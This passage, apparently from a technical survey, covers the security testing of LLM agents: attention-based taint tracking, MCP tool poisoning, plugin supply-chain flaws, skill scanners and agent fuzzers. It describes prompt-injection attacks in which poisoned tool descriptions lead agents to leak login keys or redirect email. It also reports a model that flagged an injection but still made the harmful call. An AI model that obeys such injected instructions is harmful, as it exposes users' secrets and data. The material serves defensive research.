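Querying three language models about every placeholder is slow and expensive. *Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026), which has the same lead author as the PRISM paper, reports that one of the three takes about 13 seconds and costs about four cents per placeholder. Its own method instead examines the model's internal computation. The method works on recorded calls, so it is not purely static, and an assessor needs logs from real use or from tests.

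Most current language models are transformers, which process a text as a row of positions, one for each token. In every layer, an operation called attention combines information from each position and the positions before it, giving each a weight. Units called heads perform this operation in parallel. All other operations in a layer work on a single position, so information from an email can reach the output only through attention.

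For one head, Xu and colleagues turn this into a bound. If the content at position s changes slightly, the head's output at a later position t changes by at most

a × c

times that amount, where a is the attention weight that t gives to s, and c depends on the head's parameters and the rest of the text. If a is zero, a small change at s has no effect through that head. The researchers extend the bound to all layers and have checked the proofs in Lean. In a transformer, a placeholder that no later position attends to can't influence the output, at least not through small changes.

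A model may attend strongly to text that it doesn't use. One attention head can give a placeholder nearly all its weight while another head cancels the effect. In one of the recorded calls, the model attended to a delimiter (a marker between parts of the prompt) that had no influence on its answer.

Weak attention doesn't prove that a placeholder is harmless either. The weight depends on what the placeholder contains, so different content can receive more attention. The researchers constructed an attention head that gives the recorded content a weight of about two billionths, even though replacing it would reverse the output. They found no case this extreme in real calls. On Qwen3-8B, one of the four small open models they tested, each placeholder that mattered received a weight of 0.01 or more from at least 11 heads.

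Two other obvious measurements can also miss a placeholder's influence on the output. The first is to delete the placeholder and see whether the output becomes less likely. This fails when the same content appears elsewhere in the prompt, as it would if a customer's second email quoted the first. The second is to calculate how sensitive the output is to small changes in the placeholder. That sensitivity approaches zero when the model is almost certain of its answer, even if the placeholder is the reason for the certainty.

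Sightline therefore learns from examples. For every attention head, it records how strongly the output attends to a placeholder, which gives 3,456 numbers per placeholder on Qwen3-8B. A simple statistical model, trained on calls that language models have labeled, combines these numbers into a score. Sightline treats placeholders that score below a threshold as having no influence.

### Calibrating the rate of missed flows

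The threshold comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that works with any score. Suppose an analyst has labeled calls from 999 groups of related code repositories and wants to miss at most 1% of real flows. The analyst draws one real flow at random from each group, sorts the 999 scores, and uses the tenth lowest as the threshold. If a real flow from a new group resembles the others, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. Sightline misses the flow only if its score is among the ten lowest, so the chance of a miss is at most 10/1,000, or 1%.

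Xu and colleagues tested Sightline on calls from 2,103 groups of repositories that it hadn't seen in training. With about 1% of flows missed, Sightline removed 43.9% to 65.6% of the spurious ones, depending on the model. The best competing method removed 22.4% to 37.7%. When the threshold came from a different collection of programs, Sightline still removed 43.8% to 60.1%.

The benefit is modest for a single call, because only 12–14% of the placeholders in these programs had no influence. Out of 100 placeholders, about 13 would carry taint unnecessarily. Sightline would clear six to nine of those, but would also miss roughly one of the 87 that had influence.

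The percentages depend on labels from three language models, and the values in the prompts are plausible reconstructions, not real user data. In a test that did not rely on those labels, the researchers put unique names, numbers and web addresses into placeholders and collected 476 outputs that repeated them exactly. Sightline recognized all 476 flows.

The savings matter more in an agent because of label creep, the spread of labels to steps that the labeled data did not affect. If the office assistant reads an email, ignores it and then queries the database, the query and every later step still carry the email's "untrusted" label, so a policy may block an action that the email never affected. Fides limits label creep by keeping untrusted text out of the planning model's prompt.

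To test whether Sightline reduces label creep, the researchers replayed 120 steps of an agent under attack in AgentDojo, with the threshold set to miss at most 5% of flows. Sightline removed half of the unnecessary labels, and a policy like that of Fides still blocked all 34 tool calls that carried out an attack. With only 34 such calls, the true failure rate could be as high as about 8%.

The office assistant's model is available only through a provider's interface, so nobody outside the provider can record its attention. Sightline can instead give the recorded prompt and output to an open model and measure that model's attention. In the tests, this was nearly as accurate as measuring the original model's attention, but the models treated as closed were the same four small open ones, so the tests don't show whether a small open model can substitute for a much larger commercial one.

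The 1% limit also holds only if new calls resemble the ones used for calibration, and even then it is an average, not a limit for each call. A company could calibrate Sightline on last month's mail and expect it to work on this month's, provided that the assistant and its customers stay much the same. But an attacker can keep rewording an email until the attack succeeds. The AgentDojo test included attacks in both the calibration and the evaluation, but none that adapted to Sightline. A company that lets Sightline remove "untrusted" labels therefore accepts a risk of adaptive attacks that the calibration doesn't measure.

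## Checking tools, skills and plugins loaded at run time

All these analyses cover only the components the company had when it ran them. Suppose it then connects the office assistant to a courier's server so that employees can track customers' parcels. The host code may need only one new line of configuration, but the assistant gains tools that nobody has reviewed, and its prompts now include text that the courier wrote.

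### What the agent loads

The assistant would reach the courier through MCP, which Anthropic introduced in 2024. A session begins with three steps:

1. The client, a part of the host code, asks the server for its list of tools.
2. For each tool, the server returns a name, a description in ordinary language, and a schema that lists the arguments. The arguments can have descriptions of their own.
3. The host code copies all of this into the prompt.

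The model can then call these tools like any others, but the server runs the code behind them. The model isn't shown that code, and neither is the company if the code runs on the courier's machines. The description serves as both documentation for the developer and input to the model.

A skill is a file of instructions for a particular task, sometimes bundled with scripts and reference material. Koc, Erichsen and colleagues explain in *ClawHub Security Signals* that an agent reads the full instructions when a skill's description seems useful for the task. Their May 2026 snapshot of ClawHub, the public catalogue of skills for OpenClaw, contained 67,453 skills. Only about 10% included code files, so most skills consist of text.

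Users install plugins, another kind of add-on, from online marketplaces. AIR, which sells security products for such add-ons, points out in *Plugin4Shell* that a plugin has by default the same access as the employee who runs the agent, so a malicious plugin doesn't need to gain extra rights.

### Poisoned descriptions

Tool poisoning is indirect prompt injection through a tool's description. The security company Invariant Labs coined the term in its *MCP Security Notification* (2025). In one of the report's two experiments with the coding agent Cursor, the researchers connected a server with a tool for adding two numbers. Instructions hidden in the tool's description caused the agent to read the user's private login keys and pass them to the tool as an extra argument. Cursor displayed a dialog for the user to approve the call, but the dialog didn't show the whole argument.

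In the second experiment, the malicious calculator was available alongside a trusted tool for sending email. The agent sent the user's emails to the attacker, even when the user had named another recipient. The attack didn't require anyone to use the calculator. A reviewer who examined only the email tool would have found nothing wrong with it. In the office assistant, the courier's descriptions could similarly influence the model's queries to the customer database.

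*MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026) measured how often such attacks work against eleven agent frameworks and against OpenAI's interface without a framework. Combining these twelve setups with 18 models and 45 attack scenarios gave 9,720 test cases. In each, the agent received a harmless request and had access to a legitimate server, a malicious server and a folder containing a planted secret. An attack counted as successful if the agent issued a tool call that served the attacker's purpose, or if a test server standing in for the attacker's received a request.

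Of the 9,215 attacks that ran without error, 2,113 (22.9%) succeeded. The secret reached the test server in 255 of these, and in another 487 the server received a request without the secret. In the other 1,371, the only evidence of success is that the agent issued the call. Most of those calls went to a tool on the malicious server, which recorded them without contacting the test server. The 255 confirmed leaks may therefore understate what a real attacker would have obtained.

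The model affected the attacks' success rate far more than the framework did. Rates ranged from 0.4% for Claude Fable 5 to 49.7% for Amazon Nova Pro, whereas nine of the twelve setups fell between 23.4% and 26.1%. Shaikh and Montaruli read the frameworks' code and found that none of them checks what a description contains. Two frameworks had lower rates for other reasons. Pydantic AI (16.6%) rejects a tool whose name is already in use, which blocked 14 of the scenarios, and AG2 (4.6%) rarely completed the outgoing calls that the attacks required.

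Even the best rates don't guarantee that a model will resist an attack. In four of the ten successful attacks on Claude Sonnet 5, the model labeled the instruction a prompt injection but still made the harmful call. The scenarios came from published techniques and didn't adapt to the model under test. The tests date from July 2026, and a later version of the same model may behave differently.

Five reports went to four organizations, which rejected all of them. LangChain's developers replied that their library was "not the appropriate place for any sort of validation". Microsoft answered that the documentation for its AutoGen framework describes MCP servers as trusted. deepset, the company behind Haystack, expects users to vet outside servers themselves, and the maintainers of the MCP software kit want the host application to review tool calls. These positions are consistent and leave the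 checking to whoever connects the server.

### The available checks

| Check | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Scanning the code | Whether the available files contain recognizable flaws or malware | Harmful instructions in text, and code on somebody else's server |
| Scanning the text | Whether descriptions or instructions contain suspicious wording | Wording that the scanner doesn't recognize |
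| Pinning a version | That the component is the one somebody reviewed, if the agent enforces the pin | Whether the reviewer missed something |
| Signing | Who published the component, and that nobody has altered it since | Whether the publisher is honest and careful |
| Asking for approval again | That a person had a chance to reject a change | Whether that person saw and understood it |

### Scanning the code

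A tool server is easier to analyze than the agent that uses it, because the model call happens outside the server. The analyst can mark every tool argument as a source and run an ordinary taint analysis.

This approach fits the flaws that people have found in non-malicious servers. In *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*, Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026) collected the descriptions of 1,856 tools from 100 popular server projects on GitHub. They then searched those projects' security advisories and issues, and searched the US National Vulnerability Database for flaws in any open-source MCP server. They found 53 vulnerabilities in 45 servers. In 81% of the vulnerabilities, untrusted input reached a sensitive operation. Because the database search wasn't limited to the 100 projects, the study doesn't show what share of servers have flaws.

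One example is CVE-2025-5276 in Markdownify, a server that converts web pages into formatted text. Its tool checked only that the web address wasn't empty, so an attacker who influenced the model's choice of address could make the server fetch pages from an internal network. A contributor added a filter for private addresses, but a user later pointed out that it was still insufficient. An assessor should therefore examine the repaired code, not just confirm that a fix exists.

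A server's type is a poor guide to whether it needs this work. Shi and colleagues found tools that access files, databases or the web in servers for many different purposes. The descriptions don't help much either, since only 7% mention any security restriction. The study left out servers that generate their tool definitions at run time, which are harder to check in advance.

SpellSmith, a system proposed by Shi and colleagues, adds the missing restrictions to each tool's description as security guidance and has the model review its calls before they run. In tests with 792 malicious prompts, 0.13% of attacks succeeded. This is useful extra protection for a server the company can't repair, but the flaw remains in the code, and the protection depends on the model following the added text. SpellSmith also assumes that the server isn't malicious, so it doesn't address tool poisoning.

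### Scanning the text

Text scanners look for instructions that don't belong in a description. This is difficult because legitimate descriptions also contain instructions, such as advice to use a different tool for a certain kind of file.

Shaikh and Montaruli built a simple scanner that flags tool descriptions with suspicious instructions, encoded text or unusual length. It rejected 20 of their 45 attack scenarios. It also flagged nine of 125 harmless descriptions from ten public servers, a false-positive rate of 7.2%. Six of those nine merely mentioned another tool by name. Because the sample is small, the true rate could plausibly be from 4% to 13%.

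Even a false-positive rate of 7.2% would create a lot of review work if poisoned descriptions are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 descriptions are poisoned and the scanner catches them at the same rate as in the test scenarios. It would flag four or five of the poisoned descriptions and about 71 of the harmless ones. Its precision would be about 6%, and it would still miss more than half of the attacks.

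Scans of public catalogues are much larger. *Technical Report* (2026), a study of threats from agent skills, scanned ClawHub and confirmed 76 malicious payloads. Koc and colleagues compared three scanners on all 67,453 skills in their snapshot: VirusTotal, which combines the results of about seventy antivirus engines; a static analyzer, which searches code and text for dangerous patterns; and NVIDIA's SkillSpector, which assesses the risk of a skill's instructions to an agent.

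The three scanners rarely agreed on which skills to flag. Of the skills that at least one scanner flagged, 81.9% were flagged by only one, and 468 skills (0.69% of the catalogue) were flagged by all three. Any two scanners agreed only slightly more often than chance would predict.

The scanners' results differ partly because they look for different things. ClawHub's automated review, which takes those results into account, judged 206 skills malicious and 25,504 suspicious. VirusTotal had flagged 150 of the malicious skills and SkillSpector only 14. SkillSpector had flagged 75.3% of the suspicious ones, often because a skill had far-reaching access, which may be legitimate. A company that blocked everything SkillSpector flags would lose more than a quarter of the catalogue, but blocking only what all three scanners flag would let most of the flagged skills through.

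The data can't show how many of these flags are false alarms, because the published labels come from the automated review, in which a language model made nearly all the decisions, rather than from people who had examined the skills. Koc and colleagues plan to add human judgments in a later version. For now, a reviewer can use the scans as leads, but a clean result is weak evidence of safety. Trail of Bits' *The sorry state of skill distribution* (2026) reports that the firm's own malicious skills evaded ClawHub's detector, Cisco's scanner and three scanners on another marketplace.

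### Changes after approval

A scan covers only the version examined, so it would miss a poisoned tool description added later. Invariant Labs warned in the same notification that a server can change a tool's description after the user has approved it, which the company calls a "rug pull". The notification explains how MCP makes this possible, but neither of its two experiments includes such a change.

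Invariant Labs recommends pinning, which usually relies on a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from a text or file. Changing even one letter produces a different hash. The client stores the hash of the approved description and refuses any description whose hash doesn't match.

For the courier's server, pinning would protect the description but not the code behind it. The courier, or someone who had broken into its systems, could start copying customers' addresses elsewhere without changing the description. Pinning works better for components that the company installs on its own machines, because the hash can then cover the code as well. But it also blocks fixes, so a company that had pinned an early version of Markdownify would still have the flaw in that version.

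### Plugin4Shell

Pinning also gives no protection if the agent doesn't enforce it. Plugin marketplaces pin a plugin to a commit, an exact state of the code in its repository, identified by a hash. In September 2026, AIR reported a flaw called Plugin4Shell in the coding agents Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI. The agents requested the pinned commit but never checked that they had received it, so whoever controlled the repository could substitute other code.

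The user didn't have to do anything for the attack to work. The attacker needed control of the plugin's repository, either as its dishonest author or through a stolen account. According to AIR, repository takeovers had already affected 925 skills used by 134,000 agents.

AIR informed the vendors in June. Constantin (2026), in *Plugin4Shell*, summarized their responses for The Next Web, and Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) compared them with the vendors' own pages on September 27:

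| Agent | Vendor's response |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 2.1.179 in June, but the release notes don't mention it. |
| Codex | OpenAI fixed it in version 0.146.0 and listed the new check in its public changelog. |
| GitHub Copilot | Microsoft, which owns GitHub, had not released a fix. |
| Gemini CLI | Google will not fix it, because it is retiring the program. |

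Digital Matters found no CVE for Plugin4Shell and no advisory from any of the four vendors, so a company that checked its software against the vulnerability databases would have missed it. Reading the documentation wouldn't have helped either, since GitHub's reference for Copilot describes a pinned plugin as unaffected by later changes in the repository.

The simple fix is for the agent to compare a plugin's code on disk with the pinned commit after downloading it, and stop if they differ. AIR notes that a marketplace can't fully solve the problem, because the agent interprets the pin. An assessor can make the same comparison for plugins already installed, which gives better evidence than a setting marked "pinned".

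### Signatures and repeated approval

A publisher can digitally sign a component with a secret key, and the agent can then check that the component hasn't changed since. Unlike a pin, which accepts only one version, a signature also allows new versions from the same publisher. Repairs can therefore arrive without a new review, but so can a malicious update from a dishonest publisher or a thief who has the key. Signing would not have stopped a dishonest author from carrying out a Plugin4Shell attack, but it would have stopped an attacker who had stolen only the repository account, provided that the agent checked the signature and the publisher kept the key elsewhere.

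There is little evidence yet about how well signing works for agents. Koc and colleagues describe signing as a proposed step at ClawHub that nobody had implemented by May 2026. Shaikh and Montaruli recommend signed tool definitions but did not test them.

The remaining option is to ask for approval again whenever a description changes. None of the frameworks that Shaikh and Montaruli examined compares a new description with the previous one. All of them fetch the tool list at most once per session, so the client would have to keep hashes of the descriptions between sessions. Agno, one of the frameworks, can ask the user to confirm a tool call, but this doesn't show the user that a changed description led to the call.

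The approver should see the old and new descriptions of the tool and its arguments side by side. If the courier rewrites its descriptions every week, employees will probably begin to approve them without reading them. It would be safer to disable the changed tool until someone responsible for the assistant has reviewed it.

Approving a tool cannot cover its results, because the server produces new ones for each call. Even if the tool's description is pinned and signed, a parcel's delivery note could contain a prompt injection, perhaps written by someone other than the courier. The host code should therefore restrict what the assistant can do after it reads a tracking result, as it should after the assistant reads a stranger's email.

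## Fuzzing

A restriction in the host code is only useful if it still works when the model makes an unexpected tool call. Fuzzing can test this because it runs the application on many generated inputs. It also avoids the main difficulty of static analysis, which is the need for a data-flow summary of the model call, because the application runs the real model on every prompt.

### The ordinary loop

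A fuzzer for a program that displays images would repeat four steps:

1. It picks a starting input, called a seed. The tester supplies the first seeds, such as a few valid image files.
2. It mutates the seed, for example by flipping some of its bits.
3. It runs the program on the new file and records feedback, usually which branches of the code ran. If the file reached a new branch, it becomes a seed too.
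4. A test oracle decides whether the run failed. Usually a crash counts as a failure.

A grey-box fuzzer uses information from inside the program, such as the branches it takes, while a black-box fuzzer uses only the program's results. Grey-box fuzzing has been very productive. *VeriGrey* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) notes that OSS-Fuzz, a service that fuzzes open-source software, has found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 other bugs in 1,000 projects.

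### Why the loop breaks down on an agent

The office assistant's inputs are sentences. Flipping bits in "Which customers complained this week?" produces a misspelled question, which the model either handles like the original or can't use. Bit flips are very unlikely to produce a sensible request for a different tool.

Branch coverage is also a poor guide, because the host code runs much the same way whatever the model decides. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a coding agent runs the same parts of its own code whether it reads a file or overwrites one. A fuzzer could therefore reach every branch of the office assistant's loop within a few questions and get no further guidance, after seeing only a fraction of what the assistant can do.

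The same input may also produce different runs. Wu and colleagues measured this while testing their fuzzer, ChainFuzzer. They had a language model write a request for each of 200 sequences of tools and ran every request ten times. The agents followed the intended sequence in 27.05% of the runs, but only 9.5% of the requests worked five times in a row. If every request had the same 27% chance of working, about one in 700 would have done so. Some requests must therefore have been reliable while many others hardly ever worked, and a tester can't tell from a single run which kind a request is.

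Finally, a fuzzer that checks only for crashes can miss security failures. If the assistant shows an employee a record that the employee isn't allowed to see, the database client still returns normally and the loop ends as usual.

Researchers have had to replace all four parts of the loop. They also have far fewer runs, because each one involves several model calls. Zhang and colleagues allowed 100 runs per test campaign, whereas an ordinary fuzzer can make millions.

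### AgentFuzz: starting from the sink

Liu and colleagues presented AgentFuzz at USENIX Security 2025, in the paper that contains the CheckedSearch example. The tool picks one sink at a time and tries to generate a user request that leads the agent to it.

AgentFuzz begins with a static search, using CodeQL to find every call to a function on a list of dangerous operations. It then traces the callers backward as far as the call graph allows. In the example, the trace goes from eval to CheckedSearch and stops there, but AgentFuzz needs only the names it has collected. Developers name tools after what they do, partly so that the model can choose among them. A second language model can therefore guess from the name "CheckedSearch" what a user would have to ask for, and it writes the first seed from that guess.

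AgentFuzz sends this request to the agent, records which functions run, and gives the seed a score:

F = 0.5 × S + 0.5 / x − P

S is a language model's rating, from 0 to 10, of how closely the names of the functions that ran match the names of those on the way to the sink. The distance x is the smallest number of steps in the code between any function that ran and the sink. P is a penalty of 0.2 for each time AgentFuzz has selected this seed, plus 0.1 for each time it has selected any seed for the same call chain.

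Suppose one request leads the agent to use Search and another leads it to WebSearch. Neither tool has a known path to eval, so x is infinite and the distance adds nothing. The rating might be 8 for Search, whose name resembles CheckedSearch more closely, and 2 for WebSearch. The scores are 4 and 1, so AgentFuzz continues with the first request. If it selected that request 15 times without success, the penalties would make the two scores equal. With these weights, the rating can add up to five points, while being one step from the sink adds only half a point.

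AgentFuzz mutates requests in two ways. It rewords a request so that the agent chooses a different tool, or changes the data in the request to satisfy a condition in the tool's code. Once a request reaches the sink, AgentFuzz inserts a harmless probe. The oracle is monitoring code at the sink that checks whether the probe arrives as something the program would execute.

Liu and colleagues ran AgentFuzz on 20 popular open-source agents with 828 sinks. It found 34 previously unknown flaws in 14 of the agents, and 23 of the flaws received CVE numbers. The researchers confirmed by hand that an attacker could exploit all 34. They also observed that developers often forbid dangerous actions in the prompt when they could have added a check in the code.

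The tests took 69 hours, with a limit of five minutes per sink, and cost at most $6.90 per agent in model fees. The paper reports an average of 121.8 minutes per flaw. This is the total time divided by the number of flaws, so it includes the time spent on sinks where AgentFuzz found nothing.

Tests with parts of AgentFuzz removed or replaced show how much each part contributes. The tool found only 19 flaws with generic attack prompts instead of seeds based on names, 25 without mutation, 26 when it picked seeds at random, and 27 when it scored them by distance alone.

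### The 33-fold difference in precision

Liu and colleagues also ran LLMSmith, the static tool that searches for call chains to a sink, on the same 20 agents:

| Tool | Real flaws | False alarms | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMSmith | 10 | 332 | 2.9% | 28.6% |
| AgentFuzz | 34 | 0 | 100% | 97.1% |

AgentFuzz's precision is about 34 times LLMSmith's. AgentFuzz found 34 flaws, including all ten that LLMSmith found and 24 that it missed.

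The gap in precision is so large because LLMSmith reports that a chain of calls exists, while AgentFuzz reports a flaw only after a probe has traveled through the running agent to the sink. This makes a false alarm from AgentFuzz almost impossible. In some of LLMSmith's false alarms, users had no control over what reached the sink. In others, the tool had relied on matching function names and connected functions that never call each other, or had overlooked a check that made the input safe.

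The ratio also depends on the software tested. In LLMSmith's original tests, 86% of its chains were real, so even a perfect tool could have had only about 1.2 times its precision on those frameworks.

LLMSmith's recall is low partly because it checks for only three sink functions. Of the 25 flaws it missed, 16 involved other sinks, which would be easy to add. The other nine involved indirect calls, a harder problem that AgentFuzz's approach addresses.

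AgentFuzz's recall is probably well below 97%. The figure comes from a list of 35 known flaws, 34 of which AgentFuzz itself found. The researchers found the last one by reading the code around 83 randomly chosen sinks that AgentFuzz had cleared. Users couldn't control 78 of these, strict checks protected four, and one was a real flaw. If the same rate holds for all of the nearly 800 cleared sinks, AgentFuzz missed about ten flaws and its recall is closer to 77%. But because this estimate rests on a single case, the number of missed flaws could plausibly be anywhere from one to about fifty.

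The flaw that AgentFuzz missed was in Devika, a coding agent. The dangerous text stays in the chat session and reaches the sink only after a second message. AgentFuzz sends one message per test, so it can't find flaws of this kind.

A later comparison suggests that AgentFuzz's success varies a lot between agents. *AgentLens* (2026), which presents a competing tool, reran AgentFuzz on Langflow, a program for building agents, and again found three flaws. AgentLens found 11. On the coding agent Aider, AgentFuzz identified 171 call chains to 44 sinks and wrote 30 requests, but none reached a sink. AgentLens found eight flaws in Aider. An assessor who uses AgentFuzz should therefore check how many sinks its requests reached before drawing any conclusion from a run that finds no flaws.

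### Flaws that need several tools

AgentFuzz looks for a single tool that contains a sink. Testing tools one at a time misses dangerous combinations of tools that each work as they should. In Wu and colleagues' example, an agent downloads a bug fix, saves it and then runs it. Testing only the last tool also wouldn't show the developer how a hostile file could reach it.

ChainFuzzer (Wu and colleagues, March 2026) looks for such combinations of tools. It first identifies tools whose arguments can reach a sink in their own code, then works backward to find tools that could supply those arguments. It links two tools if the result of one fits an argument of the other, or if one stores data that the other can read. These rules produce many meaningless combinations, so a language model discards those that no plausible task would require.

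The researchers checked 200 of the remaining chains by hand and found every link correct in 183. They did not measure how many dangerous chains the filter had discarded. It probably discarded some, because an injected instruction can specify a sequence that no ordinary user would want.

ChainFuzzer next needs a request that reliably makes the agent follow the chain. It runs a first version, compares the recorded tool calls with the intended ones and repairs the request. For example, if a step failed because a file didn't exist, the new version asks the agent to create the file first. ChainFuzzer accepts a request once it has worked five times in a row. On the 200 chains, these repairs raised the share of runs that followed the intended sequence from 27.05% to 95.45%, and the share of requests that passed the five-run test from 9.5% to 92.5%. These rates show that a tester can reproduce the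 sequences, but they don't measure how often the sequences would occur in normal use.

In the last stage, ChainFuzzer adds a test payload to the user's request or to outside content such as a web page, and an oracle for that type of sink checks the effect. A model's refusal can hide a code flaw from a fuzzer, and a version of ChainFuzzer that did not retry after refusals confirmed only 132 flaws.

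The full version confirmed 365 flaws in 19 of 20 agents, which had 998 tools between them. Of the flaws, 302 (83%) needed several tools in sequence. Liu and colleagues had expected most flaws to need only one prompt, based on earlier research on web software. The result is compatible with that expectation because a single prompt can make an agent use several tools.

ChainFuzzer can count a separate flaw for each chain that ends in the same tool, so its total of 365 flaws doesn't mean it is ten times as good as AgentFuzz. It found only 199 tools with reachable sinks, so many of the flaws must share a tool, and a single check in that tool might fix all of its chains. The paper also reports no CVE numbers or replies from developers.

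Who the attacker is matters too. The payload came from the user in 225 cases and from outside content in 140. Users who already have the right to run commands on the machine gain little by making the agent run one. The 140 cases are more relevant to the office assistant, since a stranger can write an email but can't ask the assistant a question. AgentFuzz tests only what a user types, so it would miss attacks that arrive by email.

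### Feedback from tool calls

VeriGrey, a fuzzer by Zhang and colleagues, tests agents for indirect prompt injection. It keeps the user's task fixed and mutates text that an attacker has placed in a tool result. It uses the sequence of tools that the agent calls as feedback, rather than branches in the code.

Suppose every test email so far has led the office assistant from the mailbox to the database and then to the code runner. A new email makes it go directly from the mailbox to the code runner. Even if the attack failed, VeriGrey keeps the email as a seed because the assistant behaved in a new way. It then makes variants of the email, adding one if the run used a tool that no earlier run had used, one if it included a new step from one tool to another, and one if the overall sequence was new. This email would get two variants, one for the new step and one for the new sequence.

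Testers can collect this feedback without access to the model's internals by adding a small amount of code wherever the agent calls a tool.

Zhang and colleagues tested VeriGrey on the 97 user tasks in AgentDojo. For each task, it had up to 100 runs to make the agent carry out a set of harmful actions, nearly nine on average. The table shows the percentage of those actions that the agent carried out at least once:

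| Model in the agent | Black-box fuzzer | VeriGrey |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37.7 | 70.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.8 | 47.4 |
| Qwen3 235B | 67.6 | 81.7 |

The percentages describe the best of many attempts, so they are not the chance that a single malicious email succeeds. They also can't be compared with success rates from benchmarks that try each attack once.

Only part of VeriGrey's lead comes from its feedback. Without the feedback, the success rate for GPT-4.1 fell from 70.7% to 59.6%. Replacing VeriGrey's method of rewording the injected text reduced the rate much further, to 44.0%. The feedback helped most with the hardest actions, which often take many steps. For these, removing it cut the success rate from 43.3% to 21.6%.

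Broader coverage does not always reveal more failures, even when the coverage measure suits an agent. *When Correct Memory Goes Wrong* (2026) tested how agents use information stored from earlier conversations. A fuzzer that aimed to reach as many stored entries as possible reached more of them but did not find correspondingly more failures. An agent may use the same entry correctly for one question and wrongly for the next.

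VeriGrey also shows how a weak fuzzer can make a defense look better than it is. On a third of the AgentDojo tasks, repeating the user's request after every tool result cut the black-box fuzzer's success rate from 41.2% to 17.4%, but VeriGrey's only from 69.7% to 65.2%. Limiting the agent to a list of tools chosen before it read any outside text worked better, cutting VeriGrey's success rate to 17.4%. The agent still completed 81.7% of its normal tasks, compared with 85.0% without the defense. This supports the advice to remove tools in the host code.

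In a test of Google's Gemini CLI, VeriGrey achieved nine of ten harmful goals, compared with six for the black-box fuzzer. The failures exposed an architectural mistake in the agent, whose command-line tool could work outside the project folder although many of its other tools could not. The researchers ran each test in a fresh container, because an agent with command-line access can change the machine and so affect the next run. Fuzzing the office assistant requires the same precaution, along with a dummy mailbox and a copy of the database.

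### When only the result is visible

A customer testing a vendor's agent may not be able to record its tool calls. *AGENTVIGIL* (Wang, Siu and colleagues, 2025) describes a black-box fuzzer for indirect prompt injection whose only feedback is whether each attack succeeded. This feedback provides very little information at first, because nearly all early attempts may fail and all failures look alike. AgentVigil compensates by starting from known attack templates, testing each variant on many tasks, and scoring variants higher if they succeed on tasks where all earlier ones failed.

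The fuzzer's attacks succeeded in 71% of cases on AgentDojo with OpenAI's o3-mini, and in 70% on a benchmark of web agents with GPT-4o, nearly twice the rates of the benchmarks' own attacks. Both models are now old, so these rates are weak evidence about current agents. The more lasting result is that the attacks also worked 67% of the time on a model the fuzzer had never used. A vendor therefore can't assume that attackers need access to its agent to prepare an attack.

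### Exhausting the machine

An agent can also fail by filling its memory or disk. Luo, Dai and colleagues, in *Autonomy Comes with Costs*, present AgentDoS, a fuzzer for such flaws. It first works out from the code how long the agent keeps its data:

- Some data disappears after each request, so a single request has to use up the machine.
- Some remains until the chat session ends, so many messages in the same session can add up.
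- Some remains permanently, so an attacker can fill the disk over many sessions.

If the office assistant saved every attachment it opened and never deleted any, it would belong to the third group. Limits on each session would not help, because the files from earlier sessions would still be there.

AgentDoS uses the same kind of feedback as AgentFuzz until a request reaches the sink. After that, it favors requests that consume more memory or disk space. Its oracle reports a failure if the agent stops responding while executing the sink.

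AgentDoS found 36 flaws in 16 of the 20 open-source agents it tested, and 15 of the flaws received CVE numbers. Luo and colleagues also gave AgentFuzz the same sinks and oracle, but it found only three of the 38 known flaws. It missed five because it starts a new session for every request, so nothing could build up from one request to the next. For the other 30, its requests reached the sink but did not use enough resources. A fuzzer is therefore good at finding only the kind of failure that its feedback rewards, and an assessor who wants to cover several kinds needs several fuzzers.

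The researchers gave each agent only the minimum hardware it required, or 4 GB of memory and 10 GB of disk space where the developers stated no minimum, so a larger server would take longer to fill. AgentDoS also probably missed many flaws. The researchers read the code around 103 of the roughly 2,000 operations it had not reported and found two real flaws. At that rate, AgentDoS would have missed about 40 flaws, which is more than it found.

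AgentDoS also costs more than AgentFuzz, at about $44 per agent, and is harder to obtain. Liu and colleagues released the AgentFuzz code, but the AgentDoS prototype is available only to researchers who pass a review, according to the archive page for *Autonomy Comes with Costs* (2026).

### Recognizing a failure

The fuzzers have reliable oracles for some failures and almost none for others. A fuzzer can easily check whether a probe ran as code or an agent stopped responding, but the office assistant's most likely failure, showing a customer's data to the wrong person, leaves no such sign. The same database query may be correct for one employee and a breach for another, depending on company rules that may not appear anywhere in the program.

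Researchers have avoided this problem by writing an oracle for each harmful action. AgentDojo, for example, has a hand-written check for every attacker's goal. VeriGrey relies on these checks, and its tests of OpenClaw used malicious skills selected because their effects would be visible in the record of the agent's actions. This works for harms that somebody has thought of, but the fuzzer will miss a harmful action that has no check.

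*ToFu* (Ananto, Prevost-Avenel et al., 2026) derives oracles from the tools' descriptions. If a description refers to "a file in the workspace", the fuzzer tests whether the tool will open a file somewhere else. A language model helps match each argument to one or more of 74 prepared checks, but the check itself determines whether the tool has failed. The fuzzer calls the tools directly and treats every argument as hostile, so it doesn't depend on a model's behavior.

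The fuzzer found confirmed bugs in 343 of 3,405 tools, spread over 118 of 273 MCP servers. Many of these tools return normally after breaking their own rules, so a fuzzer that detects only crashes would miss the bugs. The method depends on the tools' descriptions, but few of those Shi and colleagues collected mention a security restriction. When a description gives no rule, the fuzzer has to infer one, which the developer may never have intended. It also tests each tool separately, so it can't find the chains ChainFuzzer looks for.

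The agent's answer is not a reliable oracle either. *ASEval* (2026) points out that an agent may refuse a request in words and still carry it out with a tool, or give a harmless answer after leaking data in an earlier step. Its oracle therefore examines the complete record of a run, including every tool call and its result.

A tester can detect some leaks by adding a fictional customer with a unique name and an unusual amount to the test database. If an employee without access to that record sees the name or the amount, the test has failed. This detects exact copies but not an answer such as "one of your customers spends far more than the others".

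*The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) uses a counterfactual test for less obvious leaks, which checks whether the agent's tool calls would have changed if the protected data had been different. An agent's calls vary between runs even when the data is the same, so the test needs repeated runs to separate the data's influence from this ordinary variation. The test can't determine whether the influence was permitted, so someone has to state which data the agent may use for which purpose before a fuzzer can check for violations.

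### The same few agents

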